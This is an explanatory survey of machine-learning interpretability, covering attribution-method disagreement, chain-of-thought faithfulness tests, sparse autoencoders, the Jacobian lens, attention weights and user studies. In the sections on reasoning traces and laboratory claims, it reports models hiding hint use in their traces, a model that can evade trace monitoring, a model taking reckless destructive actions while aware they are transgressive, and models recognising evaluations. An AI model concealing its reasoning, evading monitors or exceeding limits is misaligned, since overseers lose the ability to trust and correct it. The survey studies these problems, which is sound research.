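Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only when both address the same question. They would first check that the methods explain the same output and use the same features, then that they share a baseline and treat absent features alike, and then that each calculation is accurate enough. They count a difference as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties, so anyone choosing a method has to decide which to give up. The checks would explain every difference in Ana's table, but she would still have to decide which question she wants answered.

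It can be hard to find out why two explanation methods differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how explanations change when a model receives age in bands instead of exact years. The value SHAP assigned to age tended to change more when the model's output changed more (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), but LIME's value showed almost no such pattern (about 0.10). LIME's surrogate may absorb the change in its constant term, it may fit a straight line to a function that now moves in steps, or LIME's results may be too noisy to show the effect. The experiment could not establish which of these was the cause. In the last two cases, LIME's apparent stability would be no reason to rely on it.

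*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool tested on German credit data and other datasets, treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. When they disagree, it directs analysts to look more carefully before acting. The warning is useful, but agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values and should agree if both estimates are good.

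Another response is to change the model so that explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models this way and lets developers control how much disagreement remains. This could also change the model's decisions. If the loan model gave 20 points for a job and 20 for savings, instead of 40 for either, then LIME, Shapley values and changing one input at a time would all credit Ana's job with 20 points. But an applicant with a job, no savings and no missed payment would fall from 80 to 60 and lose the loan.

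Even a single method can give different explanations of models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found this on 24 data sets. Explanations agreed less between models of different types, such as trees and neural networks, than between models of the same type. Suppose every past applicant had either both a job and savings or neither. A model that gave 40 points for a job and ignored savings would give all of them the same scores as the bank's model. It would also give Ana 60, but her Shapley values would be 40 for the job and 0 for the savings.

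## Explaining language models by their own words and by their internals

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Feature attribution works on these models too, but a score for each word in a 5,000-word contract would tell a lawyer little about how the model reached its assessment. Two other common kinds of explanation are text the model writes about its own reasoning and explanations drawn from studying the numbers inside the network.

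### Traces, summaries and justifications

Suppose Ana's bank replaced its points formula with a language model. Many current models would write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before giving a decision on her loan. Because each new token depends on all the text before it, the trace can affect the decision. If the model writes that her debts are 40% of her income, it can use that figure a few lines later. A post hoc explanation, such as a feature attribution, does not affect the decision. However, the trace does not record the vast number of calculations that produce each token.

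Companies that keep their models closed typically hide the full reasoning trace from customers and show only the answer or a summary (*Capable yet Parsimonious*, 2026). Customers who read the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

A model can also write a justification for an answer it already has. To create test examples, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that led to it. The resulting text reads like a solution, although the answer came first. An employee who asked the bank's model why it had refused Ana would also get an explanation written to fit a known answer.

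The usual training for reasoning models, which write long traces, does little to make those traces accurate records of how the model reached its answer. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), developers train these models largely by rewarding traces that end in a correct answer. Methods for grading individual steps exist, but these training recipes do not use them. The training therefore favours traces that help the model reach the right answer, even if they leave out much of what influenced it.

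### Slipping a hint into the question

Nobody can compare a trace line by line with the calculations inside the network, so researchers plant a cause that they know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
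4. They check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they planted biases, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These biases shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

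Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The answer changed to match the hint in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of them. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave a rate of 82.6%.

In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used keywords to compare the traces with the answers that users see. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. The results for six of the models show how much the rates vary:

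| Model | Trace acknowledges hint (Claude as judge) | Trace acknowledges hint (phrases, then panel) | Hint in trace but not in answer (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |

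DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% does not show that the model became more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model itself may have changed. The rate also depends heavily on the judge. For hints about a professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel gave a rate of 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. The phrase search would count a trace that mentions the professor without admitting that the answer depends on the professor's view. The keywords in the companion paper are even cruder, since words such as "source" and "pattern" can occur for other reasons.

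Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no effect. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so an answer that changed for some other reason could count as influenced. But this is unlikely to explain why acknowledgement rates differed between hints. Claude judged that traces acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

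Other tests change the trace itself. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably by task. If the answer stays the same after someone removes the last ten steps, the model did not need those steps to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It adds that most tests evaluate a whole response and cannot show what each step contributed.

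Ana's bank could adapt the hint test by submitting her application twice, changing only her nationality. If the decision changed but nationality did not appear in the trace, the trace would be unfaithful.

### Newer models and monitoring

AI companies also monitor traces to catch models that cheat or break rules. A trace can work for this without being fully faithful, as long as it reveals the behaviour in question. Anthropic called the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior", which means that the reasoning matches what the model goes on to do. The trace could still omit the model's reasons for doing it.

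More recently, OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra described a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its traces, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to do so. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in seemingly unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

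Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning is most faithful when a model needs it to solve a problem, it may become less informative as models improve.

### Features and circuits

The second kind of explanation starts with activations, the numbers a network's units take on as it processes a text. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is a pattern of activations that a person can interpret. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a single unit, or neuron, that activates when the model receives pictures of clowns. A circuit is a set of causally linked features that together produce some part of the model's behaviour.

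Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might represent debt as the pattern (1, 0), rivers as (0, 1) and tax as (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron would then be active for texts about rivers or tax, and nobody could tell which from that neuron alone.

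A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of possible features, only a few of which may be active at once. In its basic form, training minimises

‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a feature's pattern, scaled to length 1, and each f is that feature's strength, which cannot be negative. The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

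If the two neurons' activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly with either tax at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, or debt at 0.6 and rivers at 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ. It uses tax because that penalty is smaller. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. But a text about debt and rivers at those strengths would produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would again use tax. A feature found this way is therefore a hypothesis about the network.

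### Changing a feature to test a claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes three ways to test such a hypothesis. Ablation removes a feature, steering strengthens or weakens it, and activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In each case, the researcher predicts how the output will change and then checks.

Suppose someone asks a model for (4 + 17) × 2, and it answers 42 without showing its work. A researcher finds a pattern inside the model that seems to stand for 21 and suspects that the model added 4 and 17 first. The researcher replaces this pattern with the one for 30. If the model now answers 60, the pattern was carrying the intermediate result. If it still answers 42, the model didn't need the pattern to get its answer, even if the pattern matched what the researcher expected.

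By this standard, a written rationale or a saliency map may be a useful clue but is not a mechanistic explanation. The interventions are also imperfect, because features that share neurons overlap. Removing tax in the two-neuron example would change the readings for debt and rivers too, so a change in the output might have more than one cause.

### A case: words that Claude does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens. It looks for activations that make Claude more likely to produce a particular word later, whether or not the word ever appears. Researchers calculate a Jacobian, a table of gradients that shows how a small change in the activations at one layer of the network would affect the chance of each token appearing later. They average the results over many positions in text, which gives each token its own direction. When the model reads something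 new, the lens compares the model's activations with these directions and lists the tokens that match best.

Anthropic found the word "ERROR" in these lists when Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out. When the model read search results secretly designed to manipulate it, the lists contained "injection" and "fake". For a multi-step maths problem, the intermediate results appeared in the right order. Anthropic uses the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can read.

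The company also removed the J-space to test whether it affects the model's behavior. According to *The Model's Inner Stage* (Goltsev, 2026), this destroyed the model's flexible reasoning but left automatic tasks, such as writing fluent text, intact. The result is good evidence that the J-space as a whole matters for reasoning, but weaker evidence about any single reading. To show that "ERROR" affected what Claude did with the buggy code, someone would have to remove or replace that pattern alone.

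The readings contain noise too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions corrupt the average, and built a version of the lens that mostly discards them. Because the lens looks for tokens, it may also miss anything in the network that has no single word for it. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary, urges caution about headlines on reading Claude's thoughts, since similar claims had appeared before. For instance, a study of the older Claude 3.5 Haiku had traced hidden multi-step reasoning and how the model planned poems.

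The lens can also help check traces. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how words related to the reasoning emerge in the activations as the model writes its trace. This method detected unfaithful traces better than the others tested on two benchmarks, but the paper recommends treating the results as a diagnostic aid, not the true explanation.

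Another method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into sentences and learns by trying to rebuild the activations from those sentences. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, on a set of coding problems, the sentences indicated that Claude had registered 26% of the problems as an evaluation. The sentences can contain false claims and depend on which layer the method reads, so they need independent checks, much as traces do. The same commentary warns against rewarding models when the sentences look harmless, because the models might learn to satisfy the autoencoder.

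### What laboratories claim, and who doubts it

Laboratories now use these tools in safety assessments. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. The tools can show that activations associated with transgression were present. Calling this awareness is a further inference, and showing that the activations influenced the actions would require intervening on them.

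Researchers have become more modest about fully understanding models. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic had made a similar change, from breaking networks down into all their parts to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic's team wants to detect bad behaviour that models do not mention and find its causes. Finding one such problem is valuable, but to be highly confident that a model has no others, researchers would need a far more complete account of the network.

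*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is more hopeful. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which Cammarata attributes to a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture.

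Others disagree, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. The two percentages measure different things. Someone may recognise what each neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how billions of them produce an answer. If Cammarata is right, networks are more decomposable than most researchers thought, but no closer to being simulatable.

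Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without interpretability. They also acknowledge that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks. For example, many studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single next token, although in ordinary use it generates many.

### Who can use each kind

A reasoning trace meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability for anyone who can read it, because it presents the model's reasoning in understandable terms. Under the definition Miller uses, a trace makes a decision interpretable only if it gives the decision's real cause. The same is true of summaries and later justifications. A fluent trace may persuade people whether or not it gives the real cause, and only user studies can show whether it misleads them.

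A circuit that passes intervention tests has descriptive accuracy in Murdoch and colleagues' sense, at least for the behaviour it covers. It also makes that part of the network decomposable, but mainly for specialists. Orgad and colleagues note that users need a deep understanding of the model's internals and of specialised software. A radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features gets little from learning that layers 7 and 9 interact.

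Most of these methods also require direct access to the model's parameters and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models usually don't share. If Ana's bank rented a model from one of these companies, Ana might read a summary of the trace, but neither she nor the bank could check it against the model's internals.

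## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the faithfulness of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose Ana's bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she had saved more. This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because Ana has missed a payment and the bank's points formula rejects anyone who has.

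### Why users cannot judge faithfulness

If the bank asked Ana whether the explanation looked right, she could only compare it with her own idea of how banks decide. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. Comparing explanations with human-written ones has the same flaw, because people write explanations that reflect how they think the model should decide. Lundberg and Lee were testing plausibility rather than faithfulness when they found that people divide prize money in much the same way as Shapley values do.

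An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words as its reasons when its answer is right, and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these explanations because they would be less convinced by an answer that supposedly depended on punctuation, but every explanation would be false. Explanations can be false by accident, and people can also make them misleading on purpose.

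### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so the simplest test is to compare them with the model's. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. Suppose the bank fits a weighted sum to all eight possible applicants and counts them equally:

score = 50 + 20 × job + 20 × savings − 20 × missed payment

Applicants with a job average 70 points and those without one average 50, so a job adds 20 points in this fit. The table compares it with the LIME fit, which is weighted towards Ana. The bank approves scores of 70 or more.

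| Applicant has | Loan model | Fit with equal weights | Fit weighted towards Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings, missed payment (Ana) | 60, refuse | 70, approve | 64.4, refuse |
| Job, savings | 80, approve | 90, approve | 84.4, approve |
| Job, missed payment | 60, refuse | 50, refuse | 51.1, refuse |
| Savings, missed payment | 60, refuse | 50, refuse | 51.1, refuse |
| Job | 80, approve | 70, approve | 71.1, approve |
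| Savings | 80, approve | 70, approve | 71.1, approve |
| Missed payment | 20, refuse | 30, refuse | 37.8, refuse |
| None of these | 40, refuse | 50, refuse | 57.8, refuse |

The equally weighted fit is wrong by 10 points for every applicant. Its squared errors add up to 800, and the squared differences between the model's scores and their average add up to 3,200, so the fit explains 75% of the variance. It also matches seven of the eight decisions. The bank could truthfully report both figures, but the decision the fit gets wrong is Ana's, so an explanation based on it would give her reasons for an approval she didn't receive.

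A surrogate with high average fidelity can therefore still be wrong about a particular person. The ranking of two surrogates can also depend on the measure of fidelity. For example, the fit weighted towards Ana explains only 69% of the variance across the eight applicants, but it matches all eight decisions.

Even that fit gives the wrong reasons. It subtracts 13.3 points from Ana if she loses her job, while the model subtracts none. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that fidelity tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process, but that assumption fails here.

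Like Rudin, they expect every explanation to fail somewhere. They would therefore measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs, rather than label them "faithful" or "unfaithful". The bank could then report how faithful its explanations are for applicants like Ana.

### Removing the inputs ranked highest

A feature attribution makes no predictions, so researchers test it by removing inputs. If the attribution is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those should change it little. For pictures, Sarpong and Commey describe a version that starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, which should quickly raise the model's score for the class.

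Inputs that can replace each other make such tests hard to interpret. Ana's Shapley values are 20 for her job and 20 for her savings, but removing either one alone leaves her score at 60. Removing both lowers it to 20. A test that removed one input at a time would make both values look wrong, although they divide the credit correctly.

Pictures pose another problem, since a network may fail on a damaged picture simply because it has never seen one like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop had come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from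 lost information.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test picture, train new networks and measure their accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until the 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

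The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking on three large image datasets. Two methods that combine the results for many noisy copies of an image did much better.

But retraining produces a different network from the one that needs explaining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can get a better ROAR score while containing no information about the model. Suppose a picture has two pixels, its correct label depends only on the first, and a bad model uses the second. A faithful explanation ranks the second pixel highest, but a new network trained without it can still predict perfectly from the first, so the explanation scores badly. A rule that ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model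 does, scores well.

Song and colleagues found a similar effect in photographs of birds. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate when the removed half was a randomly placed rectangle. Neither removal used any information about the model. ROAR therefore gives better scores to blurry maps, which remove whole patches. Blurring an existing map improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. A good ROAR score is better evidence that the removed pixels help predict the label than that the original network used them.

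### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested explanations by damaging the model instead of the picture (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). If someone replaced the numbers in the loan formula with random ones and Ana's explanation stayed the same, the explanation could not have depended on the formula. The researchers ran this test on neural networks, including a large image classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

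A second test used a network trained on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed: maps changed substantially |
| GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the gradient at a late layer | Passed |
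| Guided backpropagation | Failed: almost no change when the weights were random |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Mixed: the signs changed, but the maps still looked much the same |

In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Methods like this one multiply the gradient by the picture itself, so the picture shows through. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced images that closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People who see the outline of a bird in a map may think the network recognised the bird, when the outline came from the photograph.

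Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned the failures because the test pictures often contained a single object. If the only thing in a picture is a handwritten digit, a correct map may mark the digit for both a trained and an untrained network. So they designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, marking the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. But the plain gradient passed too, so the redesigned test gave no reason to prefer either method.

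Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, the test gives better scores to maps that change more, so a map of pure noise scores almost perfectly. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the patch cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation, but substantially better in a test that covered parts of the picture.

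Weight randomisation can still expose a method that ignores the model, but how much the explanation changes is a poor basis for ranking methods. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Researchers continue to use them in a limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new way to explain image networks, includes weight randomisation as a supplementary check and acknowledges the criticism.

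### Planting a known cause

An explanation is easier to test when researchers know what the model used to make its predictions. They can plant a signal in the training data, much as they plant hints to test reasoning traces, and check whether the explanation identifies it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives the example of a watermark placed at the top of pictures labeled positive and at the bottom of pictures labeled negative.

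The model might ignore the watermark if it can predict the label from the rest of the picture. To prevent this, researchers can reassign some labels at random before adding the watermarks, so that the original picture no longer predicts the label well. A model that is still highly accurate must be using the watermark. A model could also classify a picture as negative because it has no watermark at the top, so an attribution that marks the empty top edge may be correct.

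Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that a trained model isn't guaranteed to use all of the planted features and no others. They design a network and set its weights by hand, so they know exactly what it does. The loan model offers the same certainty because its formula is visible. A method that fails on such a model may also be unreliable elsewhere, but success on a simple model is weaker evidence that the method will work on a large one.

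In these tests, the examiner usually knows what to look for, but users of a real model rarely do. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on planted signals and tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attributions and rankings of training examples. The explanations were ineffective at detecting signals the user did not already know about, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms about models that did not use the signal.

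*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations do contain significant information about whether a model relies on such a signal, even an unknown one. The two results are compatible, because a statistical measure may detect differences between explanations that a person would miss.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many language models contain a component called attention, which gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to combine its representations of the words. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map to explain an output. Unlike a post hoc explanation, the weights are part of the model's calculation, so it was natural to assume they were faithful.

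Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption in two ways. They first compared attention weights with gradients and found that the two often ranked words differently. The average rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then looked for different attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the model's highest weight was on "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same prediction. One likely reason is that these models mix information from the whole text into each word's representation before they apply attention, so a high weight on "waste" may also reflect other words.

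Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases neither removal changed the decision. They also removed items one after another until the decision changed, which often took fewer removals when they ranked the items by gradient instead of by attention weight. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

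*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) mainly criticizes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. Similarly, either Ana's job or her savings alone would have earned her the 40 points.

In their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word equal attention weight. This barely reduced performance on two news data sets, so those data sets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains anything. They then trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. The models did so, but their weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had.

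Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. In recognising diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.75 out of 1 with the original attention weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one true explanation of an output. They say that whether attention weights explain an output depends on whether the explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Jain and Wallace have the better case if it has to be faithful, since a heat map alone does not show that a word caused the output. But the weights are not arbitrary, and they can help researchers choose which words to test.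 The experiments mostly used recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### A tiered framework

No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose the TRUST framework, which grades explanation methods on five tiers of evidence. It builds on three criteria from Murdoch and colleagues (including Yu): predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance.

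| Tier | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model and method meet the three criteria for a particular task, with accuracy measured separately for important groups |
| 2 | Independent experts can review the explanations at a realistic scale, with safeguards such as blind review and deliberately wrong examples |
| 3 | Similar inputs get similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way |
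| 4 | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where researchers know the right answer |
| 5 | People act on the explanations, and new experiments or other outside evidence confirm the results |

Murdoch's criteria describe what a good interpretation needs, and the higher tiers add ways to test whether a method is reliable beyond a few chosen examples. Stability alone is not enough, because an explanation that named the missed payment for every applicant would be stable.

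Sanchez and Yu give their highest marks to iterative random forests, a method that finds combinations of inputs that many decision trees use together. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed the genes and gene combinations the method had found, mixed with mid-ranked and random combinations, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five the method had suggested. However, the framework grew out of work on this method, and Yu helped develop all four methods that the paper grades, so other researchers still need to try the framework.

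The laboratory results are strong evidence that the forest had learned something true about the heart, but they don't show that an explanation is true of the model. For example, a faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would name the word "Posting". Experts would find that absurd, and no experiment would confirm a link between the word and atheism, so the explanation would do badly on tiers 2 and 5 because the model was bad.

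Conversely, generative causal testing, a method for finding which ideas activate a region of the brain, gets the top mark on tier 5. But Sanchez and Yu warn that it uses a language model to summarise its findings, which may oversimplify them or invent something that the underlying model never learned. The bank would learn most about whether Ana's explanation is true of the loan model from the checks of descriptive accuracy in tier 1 and the tests with known answers in tier 4.

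## Testing whether people understand the model

Ana may misjudge what the loan model would do even if the explanation she gets is entirely true. Suppose her bank gives her the Shapley values: +20 for her job, +20 for her savings and −20 for her missed payment, starting from the score of 40 given to an applicant with none of these. The model would give 80 points to an applicant with a job but no savings and no missed payment, and approve the loan, because a job alone earns the full 40. But a careful reader of Ana's explanation might add 40 and 20 and predict a refusal. Researchers have to test people to find out whether an explanation leads them into such mistakes.

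### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels. Applied to a hospital's decision tree, they would look like this:

| Who does what | Example | Cost | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts do the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the tree | High: experts' time and a carefully designed experiment | The tree helps with the job it is meant for |
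| Lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the tree's output for invented patients | Lower: volunteers are easier to find and cheaper to pay | People can understand this kind of model |
| No people take part, and a measurement stands in for them | A program counts the tree's levels | Very low | The tree is small, which matters only if small trees are easier to understand |

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend that tests with experts compare the software's explanations with ones written by people. They consider a stand-in measure most appropriate after experiments have shown that it correlates with understanding. But they observe that researchers often just declare a type of model interpretable and then build algorithms to optimise it.

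### Tasks, scores and controls

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a case. If the output is a category, their score is the share of cases they predict correctly. If it is a number, such as a price, their score is the average distance between their predictions and the model's. This tests simulatability in the newer sense, since people can rely on an explanation instead of working through the calculation.

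In counterfactual simulation, people see a case and the model's output, then say what change to the case would alter the output. Open answers are slow to collect, so Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people an altered case and asked what the model would output. In error detection, the model is wrong about some cases, and researchers measure how far people's answers are from the model's output or how close they are to the truth.

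People can score well on these tests without any help from an explanation. Suppose a model classifies 85% of film reviews correctly. Someone who knows nothing about the model but judges every review correctly will predict its output 85% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, which would reduce that person's score to 50%. In the forward test, they used cases they had not explained, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and so reveals the answer. People also learn something about a model from examples alone, so the right comparison is with people who have seen the same examples and outputs without explanations.

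Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, include speed in the score:

information transfer rate = I(people's answers; model's outputs) / average time per answer

I is the mutual information, which measures how much people's answers reveal about the model's outputs. If half the outputs are positive and people always match them, each answer carries one bit, so one answer every five seconds gives 0.2 bits per second. In the experiments on book descriptions and film reviews, explanations more than doubled people's productivity. But people saw an explanation of each text while labelling it, and that explanation could have hinted at the model's output. The result is therefore good evidence that explanations speed up labelling, but weaker evidence that people could predict the model's output on a new text.

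### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on how well people predict a model's output, how closely they follow it and whether they correct its large mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model. Some had a model that used two features, and others had one that used eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The visible two-feature model was:

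price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same flats, with all eight features listed, and those with a model almost always saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between these groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. Of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment, 252 had no model and the rest were split into four groups of about 250. After practising on ten flats, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new flats, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

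People who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw none.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it. On ordinary flats, the final estimates of people with the visible two-feature model were no closer to that model's predictions than the estimates of people with the hidden eight-feature model were to theirs. They would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. People with the visible model reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

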